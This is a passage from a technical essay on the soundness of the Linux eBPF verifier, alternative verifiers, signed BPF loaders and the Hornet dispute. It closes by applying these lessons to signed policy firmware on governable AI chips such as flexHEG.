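The addition operator is surprisingly short. It adds the known parts of the two tnums, which gives the smallest possible sum, and then adds the two masks to get the largest. Any bit that differs between these two sums is unknown in the result, and so is any bit that was unknown in an input. Take the earlier example of adding 10 to 01?0, which stands for 4 or 6:

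| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum | 01110 | 14 |
| Largest sum | 10000 | 16 |
| Bits that differ | 11110 | |
| Result | ????0 | |

Vishwanathan and colleagues proved on paper that two sums are enough for numbers of any length, even though carries could run through the numbers in many ways between those two cases. They also proved that no sound operator could give a more precise tnum. They couldn't find a similar proof for the kernel's multiplication, so they wrote a new algorithm that they could prove sound. It was also a third faster on average, and Linux adopted it.

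Linux has since replaced that one too. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) describes the algorithm the kernel has used since version 6.18. It works like long multiplication, going through the multiplier digit by digit and adding a shifted copy of the other number for each 1. When a digit is unknown, it computes the total both with and without the copy and combines the two.

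If the program multiplies 3 by ?1, which stands for 1 or 3, the answer is 3 (0011) or 9 (1001). These agree in two of their four bits, so the new algorithm records ?0?1. The old one treated the shifted copy as two separate unknown bits, although they must be equal because they come from the same unknown digit. It therefore recorded ???1, which allows every odd number up to 15. In a test on 10 million random pairs of 31-bit tnums, the new algorithm was more precise in 95.6% of cases.

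Edamana and colleagues proved it sound for all bit widths in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. They also proved a C version correct, but it isn't the one Linux currently runs. The kernel passes tnums to functions by copying them, which the researchers' tools don't support, so their version passes pointers instead. The difference is small, and they suggest that the kernel could use the verified version behind a thin wrapper.

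### Proofs about the compiler

A proof about the verifier covers only the bytecode, not the machine code that a JIT compiler produces from it. In 2020 Luke Nelson and colleagues at the University of Washington built Jitterbug, which checks JIT compilers much as Agni checks operators. They used it to write and verify a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors, and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five existing compilers, including the two for x86.

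The following year, Krysiuk reported the bug in which x86 jumps could land in the wrong place. Jitterbug mainly checks that the machine code for each bytecode instruction does the same thing as that instruction, but this bug was in the repeated passes that work out the distances between instructions.

### The case that the proofs left out

In November 2026, Vishwanathan and colleagues showed that Agni and the other proofs of the verifier's operators all assumed that an abstract value stands for at least one number.

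Agni's requirement for jumps applies to every pair of numbers for which the condition is true. If a branch is impossible, there are no such pairs, so the requirement is met even if the verifier records nonsensical values there. The operator still counts as sound. This is safe because no run will ever take the branch. But the verifier sometimes fails to detect that a branch is impossible and continues analyzing it, and the rest of its code is written for sensible input.

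The contradiction can be hard to see. Suppose a register has the interval [5, 11] and the tnum ?100, which stands for 4 or 12. Each is valid by itself, but no number fits both. Comparing end points doesn't reveal this, because 4 lies below the interval and 12 lies above it. A later step might then produce an inverted interval and trigger the reset to "any value" described earlier.

That reset caused false rejections. On the impossible path, the register might now appear to point anywhere, and the verifier would reject the whole program because of code that could never run. This kind of fault caused the cluster outage mentioned earlier, in which the verifier rejected Cilium's programs and people lost their network. It was a failure of precision that let nothing unsafe into the kernel.

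Kernel developers had been fixing individual cases for more than three years. Vishwanathan and colleagues offer a general test, built on a function called tnum_step. Given a tnum and a number, it finds the next larger number that matches the tnum, using a fixed handful of bit operations. For the example above:

1. Is 5, the bottom of the interval, in the tnum? No.
2. What is the next number in the tnum after 5? It is 12.
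3. Is 12 within the interval? No, so no number fits both.

Checking all five abstract values takes more work, because the 32-bit ranges repeat about four billion times across the 64-bit numbers. The check can be reduced to at most 12 combinations, each needing at most two steps. Before the verifier follows a branch, it narrows a copy of each register and tests whether any number still fits. If none does, it skips the branch.

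The modified verifier gave the same verdict as the original on all 5,563 program configurations taken from the kernel's tests and from Cilium, and verification took 1.48% longer on average. The extra work happens only at load time, so it shouldn't slow the programs themselves. The benefit showed up in programs written to provoke the fault. The original verifier rejected five small, safe programs that the modified one accepted. In another test, an impossible branch led to a loop of 350,000 iterations. The original verifier hit its limit of a million instructions, while the modified one finished after 10 instructions.

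Linux has merged tnum_step and uses it to tighten bounds, but the paper doesn't report that the full test has been merged. Caution may be justified, because skipping a contradictory branch is safe only if all the operators are sound. Otherwise the contradiction might be the verifier's own error. In CVE-2021-3490, an impossible interval, [1, 0], arose on a path that programs did take. A verifier that resets such a register to "any value" will probably reject the program, but one that skips the path would leave live code unchecked. The repair therefore makes the verifier more precise but more dependent on soundness proofs.

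### The bugs of 2026 and the proved operators

Agni covers the operators for arithmetic and jumps, and the serious bugs of 2017, 2020 and 2021 were in that kind of code. The serious bugs of 2026 were in other parts of the verifier. CVE-2026-72111 affected how it handles loads. CVE-2026-43030 affected how it compares packet pointers during state pruning, and CVE-2026-53081 affected how it compares linked numbers, in a function that Red Hat identifies as regsafe(). The recurring error in 32-bit links involved a jump, but it arose when the verifier passed information from the jump to other registers. The missing marks for atomic instructions were in the backward walk.

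Bugs have become rarer in the parts of the verifier that researchers have proved correct, and the people looking for bugs have moved on to the unproved parts. This is what one would expect if the proofs worked, though a handful of bugs can't prove much. Lyu and colleagues suggest that formal proofs haven't got much further than ranges because the verifier is large and constantly changing.

### PREVAIL, a different verifier

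A cleaner verifier might do better if the Linux verifier's problem is that it grew piece by piece. PREVAIL, first described in 2019, is a separate eBPF verifier that runs in user mode and follows the standard theory of static analysis more closely than the Linux verifier does. Microsoft's eBPF for Windows uses it.

PREVAIL can record relations between registers in the form *x* − *y* ≤ *c*. Linux handles only a special case, by linking registers that differ by a constant. PREVAIL has no tnums, however. Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that it therefore can't have contradictions between intervals and tnums, but also can't track single bits. Its relations wouldn't be enough by themselves for the earlier example of two stack traces in one buffer, because the limit there is on the sum of a position and a length.

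PREVAIL's own soundness bugs appeared in vulnerability databases on 2 September 2026. In CVE-2026-53706, PREVAIL marked programs as safe even though they used 32-bit instructions to add to or subtract from a pointer. Such an instruction silently corrupts the pointer by setting the upper half of the result to zero, as Enginsight's *CVE-2026-53706* (2026) explains. OSV's *CVE-2026-53706* (2026) rates the bug's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

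Two other PREVAIL vulnerabilities published that day had severity scores of 9.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-53671* (2026) describes how PREVAIL treated writes to a program's context as having no effect. OSV's *CVE-2026-53670* (2026) reports that PREVAIL could skip updating a pointer's offset after an addition if it wasn't certain of the register's type, and so accept an out-of-bounds access. PREVAIL 0.2.4 fixed all three vulnerabilities.

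These bugs don't affect Linux, which doesn't use PREVAIL, but they closely resemble the bugs in Linux's own verifier. One confuses the two halves of a register, and in each, the code failed to handle a case and accepted the program. The theory behind PREVAIL was not at fault, but it can't stop a programmer from forgetting a check. Replacing Linux's verifier would exchange one large trusted program for another, and Lyu and colleagues expect that any alternative would be hard to keep up to date with new eBPF features.

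### Proofs that come with the program

Sun's proposed kernel patches would keep the verifier but let user programs help it. In his earlier example, the verifier needlessly allows for a position of 511 in a 501-byte value. Under the proposal, it would request a proof from user mode instead of rejecting the program immediately. The proof would have to show that if the original number *x* is at most 499, its lowest nine bits, *x* AND 511, are at most 500.

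A solver there can find a short proof that *x* AND 511 is at most 499. Clearing bits never makes an unsigned number larger, so *x* AND 511 ≤ *x* ≤ 499. The kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof can take a lot of time and complicated software, but that software doesn't have to be correct, because the kernel rejects bad proofs. Cai and Nagarakatte's proof-carrying BPF programs and an earlier system called ExoBPF use the same idea.

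Both the proof checker and the code that translates the program's state into a condition to be proved must be correct. If that code produces the wrong condition, a valid proof of it does not show that the program is safe. The proposal also does little directly for soundness, since the verifier requires a proof only when it would otherwise reject the program. In Paul's attack, the verifier wrongly accepted the program, so it would not have required a proof.

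The indirect benefit could be larger. Several soundness bugs came from code that developers had added to avoid false rejections. If programs can supply the missing arguments, the kernel needs less of this code, and developers might eventually remove some of what is already there.

Studies differ on how often the verifier rejects safe programs. Every rejected program in the Rex study described earlier was safe. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from forums, bug reports and kernel tests, and found that the program was at fault in 191 of them. Of the other 44, developers had fixed 18 in the compiler, 14 in the environment and only 12 in the verifier. The samples explain much of the difference between the studies. The Rex study looked at changes that experienced developers made to get past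 the verifier, while Zheng and colleagues included questions from people who were probably still learning.

They also show that some of the frustration comes from unhelpful error messages. One message in their sample had nine different causes. Their tool, bpfix, reads the verifier's log and reports where the program lost the property it needed to pass. A language model repaired 38 of 75 programs at the first attempt when given bpfix's output, compared with 22 when given the raw log. The tool runs outside the kernel, so it adds nothing to the trusted computing base, whereas a more capable verifier would.

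### Safe languages and isolation

Rex drops the verifier. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and compile them directly to machine code. The compiler inserts a run-time check where it can't be sure that an array index is valid. Rex adds a library of safe wrappers for kernel functions and a runtime that stops programs that take too long.

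This removes most false rejections, but it makes Rex's safety depend on the Rust compiler, whereas eBPF's safety doesn't depend on the compiler that produced the bytecode. The Rust compiler is many times the size of the verifier and was not designed to withstand hostile input. The kernel also can't determine from machine code that a safe compiler produced it, so it needs a signature from someone who can vouch for that.

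Run-time isolation instead limits the damage when the verifier is wrong. SafeBPF, a research prototype from 2024, confines an eBPF program to its own region of memory. It does this either by inserting instructions that force every address into the region, or by using a feature of some Arm processors that compares a tag in each pointer with a tag on the memory. If the verifier has miscalculated a bound, the stray access then fails or lands somewhere harmless. In tests, SafeBPF added up to 4% overhead to whole applications. The eBPF programs themselves probably slow down by more, because applications spend most of their time outside eBPF. Starovoitov wanted to avoid this slowdown in filters that have only nanoseconds per packet.

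Isolation would have contained many past bugs. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Improving eBPF Complexity with a Hardware-backed Isolation Environment* (2024) counts 36 of 60 eBPF CVEs (60%) in the verifier, compared with 44% in Mohamed and colleagues' smaller sample. But helpers run outside the isolated region, so a program could still exploit a bug in a helper. Huang's *Research Update* (2026) presents a compromise called ePass, which uses run-time checks for properties that are hard for the verifier to establish in advance, such as limits on execution time and the validity of helper arguments.

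| Approach | Must be correct for memory safety, besides the processor and the rest of the kernel |
|---|---|
| Linux today | The verifier, the JIT compiler, the helpers |
| PREVAIL | PREVAIL, the JIT compiler, the helpers |
| Proofs with the program | The same as Linux today, plus the proof checker and the code that writes the questions |
| Rex | The Rust compiler, Rex's library and runtime, whoever signs the result |
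| SafeBPF | The code or hardware that confines the program, the JIT compiler, the helpers |

### Keeping up with the verifier

All of this work has to keep up with changes to the verifier. *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) dates a new analysis of which registers a program will still read to March 2025, and a similar one for stack slots to that September. Linux 6.18 added the new tnum multiplication. In April 2026, circular ranges replaced the four intervals, but Agni's proofs, which cover versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1, still describe the intervals.

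Methods that work from the kernel's current source handle changes to the verifier best. Researchers can rerun Agni, although a change as large as circular ranges requires them to restate the conditions the operators must satisfy. State embedding needs even less upkeep because it only checks whether the verifier's record includes the values that actually occurred, regardless of how the verifier produced that record. A specification like SpecCheck needs new rules for every new kernel function, and PREVAIL's developers have to reimplement each feature they want to support.

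Isolation depends least on testing or proving the verifier. A mask or a tag confines a stray pointer in the same way whether the verifier's mistake was in an interval, a link between registers or a skipped path. It would therefore also protect against mistakes in parts of the verifier that no proof covers or that developers have yet to write.

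## What a signature on a program proves, and what it does not

Signatures depend on who wrote the code. Of the other approaches, only Rex does too, because it needs someone to vouch for its compiled programs. A developer uses a private key to compute a signature over some bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Linux has long been able to require signatures on kernel modules. Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reported that Linux 6.18 would add signatures for eBPF programs. Developers replaced that scheme with a stricter one in 2026.

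### Why the loaded bytes differ from the built ones

In the simplest scheme, the developer would sign a program's bytecode after building it, and the kernel would check the signature before loading it. This check would fail for most real programs, because their bytecode changes between signing and loading.

Line 6 of the packet counter puts a reference to a map, its file descriptor, into r1. The kernel assigns this number only when the user program creates the map. If the developer signed the counter with a 5 in that line and the kernel then assigned 7, the line would have to change and the signature would no longer match.

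Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* lists other details that depend on the target machine:

- **Field offsets.** A tracing program may read one field of a kernel structure, such as a process's ID. The field's position varies between kernels, so libbpf, the usual library for loading eBPF programs, looks it up in the running kernel and writes it into the bytecode.
- **Kernel functions and variables.** The program refers to these by name, and each name has to become an identifier or an address in the running kernel.
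- **Global variables.** These live in maps that don't exist until someone loads the program.

So there is no fixed string of bytes that a developer could sign in advance and the kernel could later load. (Programs that need none of these changes are an exception, and developers can sign them directly.)

Kernel modules need similar changes, but the kernel makes them itself after checking the signature on the original file. For eBPF, libbpf does much of this work in user mode before it passes the program to the kernel.

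### A signed program that loads the others

Linux solves this by moving the work into a second eBPF program, the loader, which runs in the kernel and makes the bpf() calls that libbpf would otherwise make. The loader's data consists of the real programs, descriptions and initial values of the maps they need, and a record of the places to fill in. The loader refers to this data by its position in a list of maps instead of by file descriptor, and it uses no kernel-specific offsets or addresses. Its instructions are therefore the same on every machine, so the developer can sign them.

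In the current version, the process goes like this:

1. On the developer's machine, a tool called bpftool generates the loader and its data and signs the two joined together. It also computes a hash of the loader's instructions, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different instructions.
2. On the target machine, a user program creates a map for the data and attaches the loader's hash to it. This makes the map exclusive, meaning that only an eBPF program with that hash may use it.
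3. The user program copies the data into the map and freezes it. From then on, no user program can change the contents.
4. The user program submits the loader and the signature, and names the keyring (a set of trusted public keys) that the kernel should use.
5. The kernel confirms that the map is exclusive and frozen, appends its contents to the loader's instructions, and checks the signature over the whole.
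6. If the administrator has set up a security module with rules for eBPF, it can refuse the load.
7. The verifier checks the loader as it would any other program.
8. The loader runs. It creates the maps, fills in the missing details and loads the real programs, which the verifier checks in turn.

The real programs carry no signatures of their own. The kernel relies on the loader to install what its signed data describes.

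Freezing and exclusivity prevent a race like the one that makes path rules unsafe in seccomp filters. Without them, another process or eBPF program could change the data after the kernel had checked it. *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (Borkmann, 2026) reports that Sashiko, an automated code reviewer, found such a race in the first version of these patches, in the handling of the list of maps. The kernel now looks up each map once and uses the same map for both the signature check and the program. It also rejects a signed program that tries to use any map that the signature doesn't cover.

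### Who checks the data

In the Linux 6.18 scheme, which KP Singh wrote, the signature covered only the loader's instructions. Those instructions contained the expected hash of the data, so the signature protected the data indirectly. Singh's *libbpf: Update light skeleton for signing* describes how the kernel hashed the contents of the map holding the data after the user program had frozen it. When the loader ran, it compared the two hashes and stopped if they differed.

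| | Linux 6.18 scheme | 2026 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The signature covers | The loader, including a hash of its data | The loader and its data |
| What checks the data | The loader, when it runs | The kernel, before it accepts the loader |
| When a security module decides | After the check on the loader, before the check on the data | After both checks |
| A loader that lacks a check on its data | Loads if its signature is valid | Needs no check of its own |

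The first release with the 2026 scheme appears to be Linux 7.3. Linus Torvalds merged the eBPF changes for 7.2 on 17 June, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/tools/testing/selftests/bpf/progs/test_signed_loader_map.c*. The new scheme entered the eBPF developers' tree three weeks later, on 8 July (patchwork-bot+netdevbpf, 2026, *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*). Its kernel documentation was in the main source tree by late August, after 7.2 had come out and before the first test version of 7.3. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, dates the finished release to 18 October.

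### The argument over the timing

The change followed a long dispute between eBPF developers and the developers of Linux's security modules. In the 6.18 scheme, the security hook for loading eBPF programs ran before the loader, so a module such as SELinux had to allow or refuse the loader before anything had checked its data.

Paul Moore, who maintains the framework for security modules, and James Bottomley, another kernel developer, thought this was the wrong order. A module could record that it had admitted a properly signed program, and the loader could then detect altered data and stop loading the program. Alden quotes Bottomley as saying that all the integrity conditions should be satisfied by the time the kernel calls the hook.

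They also disliked having to trust each loader's own check. Anyone who wanted to rely on a signature had to disassemble the loader to confirm that it made the comparison correctly. Moore (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, asked how an administrator would know whether a loader had a bug in this code, especially if an outside supplier provided it without source code.

Blaise Boscaccy of Microsoft warned in *Reintroduce Hornet LSM* (2026) that the kernel could store a map's hash before the map was frozen. Altered data might then pass the comparison under the old hash. Singh had argued in *Signed BPF programs* (2025) that freezing and exclusivity left no such gap. Borkmann's tests of 3 June 2026 include one named "hash_requires_frozen", so if the gap was real, developers had apparently closed it by then.

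The eBPF maintainers thought a trusted loader was enough. Singh argued that once the kernel had verified the loader's signature, it could rely on the loader to check the rest, and that this was equivalent to signing everything. The code for the check came from libbpf, which the eBPF maintainers look after in the kernel's source tree. Singh kept asking which security policy needed more than this, since a security module could already refuse every unsigned program. Moore had no single policy in mind, but wanted administrators to be able to write their own, which they couldn't do if the result of the loader's check arrived after the module's decision.

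Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting archive. A signature on the archive covers the code that unpacks it, so the unpacked files don't need their own signature. He also pointed out that the kernel calls the hook for modules before it finishes loading them. Bottomley replied that the code that finishes loading a module is part of the kernel, whereas a signed loader comes from outside it.

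The eBPF maintainers seem to have been right about the cryptography. If the loader's comparison is correct, altered data never becomes a loaded program, and Borkmann called the chain of hashes sound even as he proposed replacing it. But a developer could also sign a loader whose comparison was missing or faulty, and the kernel would have accepted that loader along with whatever data someone supplied. Nothing would have appeared broken, because genuine data would still load normally. Missing precision marks in the verifier went unnoticed for the same reason.

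### Hornet

Boscaccy's solution was Hornet, a security module that reached its seventh version in May 2026. When someone loaded a signed loader, Hornet compared the hashes of the loader's maps with hashes in the signature. It also distinguished programs signed under the 6.18 scheme from fully checked ones. Hornet let other modules decide which programs to refuse.

The eBPF maintainers rejected Hornet, mainly because it read the maps through eBPF's internal interfaces. Moore answered that Hornet only called a function that returns a map's hash, and that parts of the networking code reached much further into eBPF's internals.

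On 2 June 2026 Torvalds ordered Hornet removed from linux-next, the tree where developers test changes together before a release, and wrote that he would never merge it. Torvalds (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, explained two days later that he was not competent to judge between the two models, so he had to rely on the maintainers' opinions. Three eBPF maintainers had objected and suggested alternatives, and he had not seen anyone on the other side try them. Moore, by contrast, wrote that Hornet's supporters had been trying to collaborate with the eBPF developers for over a year, and that Hornet changed no eBPF code.

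Torvalds also saw no point in telling a module whether a signature had passed, because a program that failed wouldn't load anyway. That is true when the loader's signature is bad, but in the 6.18 scheme the data could still fail its check after the module had made and recorded its decision.

Torvalds (2026) softened his position slightly on 5 June, writing that he might one day be convinced that the eBPF developers were wrong and "overly difficult". He didn't have to decide, because on 10 June Borkmann posted patches that made the kernel check the loader's data itself before calling the hook.

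Moore (2026), in *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, welcomed Borkmann's patches the next day as a significant improvement. He was also surprised, because Singh and Starovoitov had argued so strongly against this kind of scheme, and he noted how closely it resembled patches Boscaccy had sent in September 2025. Boscaccy's version kept existing signed loaders working but added to the kernel's interface. Borkmann's left the interface unchanged but required developers to regenerate their signed loaders. Borkmann (2026), in *bpf: Verify signed loader metadata at load time*, acknowledged Boscaccy's proposals and described the late check as the core of the security developers' objection.

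Moore and Starovoitov still disagreed about the hook, which Borkmann had moved to after the signature check so that security modules would have the final result. Moore (2026) objected that a process could now make the kernel allocate up to 8 megabytes, enough for a program of a million instructions, before SELinux refused it. Starovoitov (2026) thought this was far too little to threaten a machine, but Moore pointed out that a user can run many processes at once.

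A second hook would have avoided the move, but Borkmann thought it would make the first almost useless, because a module at the first hook could never apply the rule "admit only verified programs". Instead, he moved the large allocations to after the hook. Moore offered to withdraw his objection if both moves went into a single patch, so that nobody could easily adopt one without the other, and Borkmann agreed. Torvalds had sided with the eBPF maintainers, but the security developers got most of what they wanted.

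### What the kernel does with a valid signature

By default, the kernel records the result of the signature check and rejects a program with a bad signature, but it still loads one with no signature. An attacker with the right to load programs could therefore leave the signature out. To require signatures, an administrator needs a security module with a rule that rejects unsigned programs. According to the kernel's documentation, which includes an example rule written as an eBPF program, none of the modules that come with Linux provides such a rule yet.

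A rule that accepts any valid signature would not be enough, because the process that loads the program also chooses the keyring, which can be the user's own. A valid signature may therefore show only that the program was signed with a key matching one the same user added. The example rule accepts signatures checked against the system's keyrings, and accepts a user's key or keyring only if it is on a list. It also logs each decision, including refusals.

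Requiring every program to be signed also breaks useful software. Cilium and the tracing tool bpftrace generate eBPF programs on the machine where they run, so no developer can sign the programs in advance. Singh considers several ways around this in his conference slides, *BPF Signing*. One is to let certain applications load unsigned programs if the applications come from a protected part of the disk. He warns that this can go wrong if the allowed applications include a general-purpose tool like bpftool, which will load whatever program its user specifies.

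Another option is to give an application a temporary key. Cilium could get approval from a signing service, sign its programs, and then destroy the private key so that nobody could sign anything else with it. This seems safer, but the signature then shows only that an approved application generated the program on this machine, not that a person looked at it.

### Failures that a signature stops

If an administrator has a good rule in place and attackers can't change it, an attacker who alters a program on disk or in transit can't get it loaded, because the signature no longer matches. An attacker also can't load a program of their own, even after taking over a process that holds CAP_BPF.

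Requiring signatures helps a lot against verifier bugs. Paul's attack and others like it need a program written for the purpose, and only someone who can get a program signed can then give the verifier one. Signatures on eBPF programs don't restrict classic BPF, however. Seccomp filters use classic BPF and reach the kernel by a different route, so the speculative attacks in *Training Solo* would still work on a vulnerable machine.

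According to the kernel's documentation, a signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". A signed program needs the same privileges as an unsigned one and goes through the same verifier.

| Failure | Does a signature stop it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a program after the developer signs it | Yes | |
| Someone without a trusted key submits a hostile program | Yes, if a rule requires trusted signatures | The verifier |
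| The signer makes an honest mistake | No | The verifier, testing and review |
| Someone steals the signing key | No | The verifier, and removing the key from the keyring |
| Hostile input reaches a genuine program | No | The verifier, and limits on who can supply the input |
| Someone loads an old signed version with a known flaw | No | A rule against withdrawn versions, or a new key |

### Honest mistakes

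The verifier is much better at catching accidents than at stopping attacks. Ordinary programs rarely trigger its soundness bugs, so even a verifier with several undiscovered ones should catch most accidental memory errors. Signatures complement the verifier by keeping out most of the people who would look for its weak points.

Neither a signature nor a verifier catches a program that is safe to run but does the wrong thing, such as a signed firewall that drops the wrong packets.

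Such mistakes may become more common as people sign programs faster. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, in their October 2026 slides *shirudo*, propose a platform that sends small signed eBPF programs to large groups of servers to shield them from newly discovered kernel flaws. AI agents would read reports of flaws, write test cases and draft the programs, and an operator would sign the results. In one example from the slides, such a mitigation took 26 to 30 hours to reach a whole fleet, and the slides describe even 24 hours as too long. But an operator who has to sign within an hour or two can't review a program very thoroughly, and the signature doesn't show how thorough the review was.

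### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals a signing key can sign a hostile program, and the verifier is again the main obstacle. Breaking into the build system can work just as well, because the attacker can change the program before the developer signs it, and the signature will still be genuine. In the argument over the loader, Starovoitov said that signing has no value without a trusted build system. Boscaccy listed protection against supply-chain attacks among Hornet's benefits, but Hornet would have protected only against changes made after signing.

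Removing the public key from the keyring stops the kernel from loading any more of the attacker's programs. It also blocks loading of genuine programs signed with the same key until their developer signs them with a different one. Programs already running are unaffected, because the kernel checks signatures only at load.

### Hostile input

The people who supply a program's input are often not its author. Suppose an honest developer had mistakenly written the earlier program with the 48-byte map value and signed it, and the verifier had accepted it because of CVE-2023-2163, the bug with the missing precision marks. Anyone who could send the machine a packet containing 900 and 0 could then have made the program read outside the value, without needing a key, an account on the machine or any right to load eBPF programs.

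Programs also read input from maps. The signature covers the initial values that the loader puts into the real programs' maps, but those maps can change as the programs run. If a signed firewall reads its list of blocked addresses from a map, a process with write access to the map can empty the list without changing the program.

A signature also does not keep a program running. An attacker with root could detach the firewall instead of tricking it. Shirudo therefore adds a separate defence. It labels the platform's files and active attachments, and an eBPF program at the kernel's security hooks stops all other software, even software running as root, from interfering with anything labelled.

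### Old versions

Suppose a developer signs version 1 of a program, finds a flaw in it and signs a corrected version 2. Both signatures remain valid, because each still matches the bytes it was made for. The signatures cover the instructions and the contents of the frozen maps, and the documented scheme has no version number for the kernel to compare. An attacker who is allowed to load signed programs can therefore load version 1 and exploit the flaw.

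The developer could switch to a new key and have administrators remove the old one, but would first have to re-sign every program still in use. An administrator could also add a rule that blocks particular versions. That rule has to reach each machine before the attacker does, and someone has to keep it up to date.

Old versions would matter more if unprivileged users could load certain signed programs, which is another idea in Singh's slides. He presents it as a way to restore unprivileged eBPF, which Linux gave up because of speculative execution attacks. It would be much safer than the old arrangement, since users couldn't load their own programs. But any user could pick the oldest version that still had a valid signature, and for many kinds of program could also choose its input.

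## What the record implies for signed policy programs on AI chips

On a Linux machine, an administrator decides whose signatures to accept. Some designers of governable AI chips would give that decision to a group of governments, possibly rivals, and prevent the chip's owner from overruling them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal of this kind, called flexHEG.

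### The flexHEG design

A flexHEG device is a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the device's secret keys, and it can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It can inspect data and instructions passing in either direction, and it encrypts and signs what leaves.

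For verification, the device could produce signed evidence for a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train" without revealing the model. For enforcement, it could block the chip when a workload breaks a rule. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules.

Updates can be voluntary if the device only verifies claims, because the evidence shows which version produced it. Enforcement is harder, since an owner who dislikes a new rule could decline to install it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the guarantee processor block the chip unless it receives new firmware regularly, for example every three months.

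### The published update check

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for deciding whether to accept an update. In words:

1. Compute a hash of the new firmware.
2. Take the next signature from the list that came with it.
3. Skip the signature if its signer is not authorised or already counts towards the total.
4. Check the signature against the signer's public key, and add one to the total if it is valid.
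5. Accept the firmware when the total reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Any *k* of the *n* authorised signers can approve an update. The signature check establishes that they approved exactly these bytes, but it doesn't examine what the code does.

It doesn't compare version numbers either, although Petrie and Aarne's design deals with old versions elsewhere. The guarantee processor would refuse to start firmware older than a stored version number. The chip would also need a licence (a signed permission to run for a limited time), which could state the oldest version allowed.

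An update may change the list of signers, the value of *k* or the check itself. Petrie and Aarne present this as useful flexibility, but it would also let *k* signers approve firmware that permanently removes the others. They also suggest that a smaller majority could approve changes to a parameter file if the new values stay within a set range. The device would then have to check an update's contents, which the pseudocode doesn't do.

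*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how states might divide the votes on updates. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes can't block it, because the other seven are enough. If an update needs *k* votes out of *n*, a veto takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (The report gives *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) A state without a veto would risk the others approving a rule that slows down the type of chip or model it mainly uses. Major states would probably insist on a veto, so the report's basic version requires every signer to approve.

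If signing requires unanimity, however, one state could refuse to sign anything and let everybody's chips lock when the current version expires. The report proposes letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend that version. But if the group is too small, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

### What exists in late 2026

Nobody appears to have built a complete flexHEG device. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates it as needing research and development, meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Proposals that require several parties to sign before a training run can start rank lower, as "speculative". Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but this is a small part of the design. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment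 by 2027. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the mechanism.

US lawmakers have concentrated on where chips go. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. None of these methods requires a policy program. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", while a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that congressional leaders had cleared three export bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill.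 The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

However, researchers have run eBPF policies on GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. In *gpu_ext*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) added hooks to Nvidia's driver and to the code that runs on the GPU. Their policies control, for example, which data stays in the GPU's memory. These policies increased throughput by up to 4.8 times.

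The existing Linux verifier checks these programs, and a second pass adds rules for the GPU. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and a group works best when all its threads take the same branches. The second pass therefore rejects a program if a branch depends on a value that could differ between threads in a group.

The driver keeps final control over memory. A policy can reorder the list of memory regions that the driver may move out of the GPU, but it can't remove a region from the list. A bad policy of this kind should therefore slow the GPU rather than crash it.

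*The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (Yang and Quinn, 2026) extends the idea to network cards and memory switches. The network card matters here because Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor. In this early work, Yang and Quinn compiled policies on a programmable network card but modeled the speed-ups rather than measuring them.

Both systems run policies for the machine's administrator, who can also remove them. A governance mechanism would have to keep its policies running even if the administrator wanted to remove them.

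### Comparing the threat models

Much of the Linux record comes from a period when any user could submit a program. The premises are different on a chip:

| Premise | eBPF open to every user | Policy programs on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the program | Anyone, including the attacker | Authors whom at least *k* signers approve |
| Who supplies its input | Often strangers, for example in packets | Mainly the owner, through the workload |
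| Whose side the owner is on | The defender's | Possibly the attacker's |
| Who can tamper with the hardware | Usually only the owner | Also the owner |
| Who sets the policy | One administrator | Several signers, who may distrust one another |
| What one good exploit gives | Control of a machine | Freedom from the rules on every chip with the same flaw |

gpu_ext is closer to the chip case in one respect. Zheng and colleagues trust the administrators who load policies but assume that the code may contain mistakes. On a governed chip, the program's authors would have a similar role, but the owner would have a strong motive to find their mistakes.

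How hard an owner tries to get around the rules depends on who the owner is. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to rely on a few trusted employees, because a larger group might include a whistleblower. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty could employ hundreds of people, and a state openly breaking one could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws.

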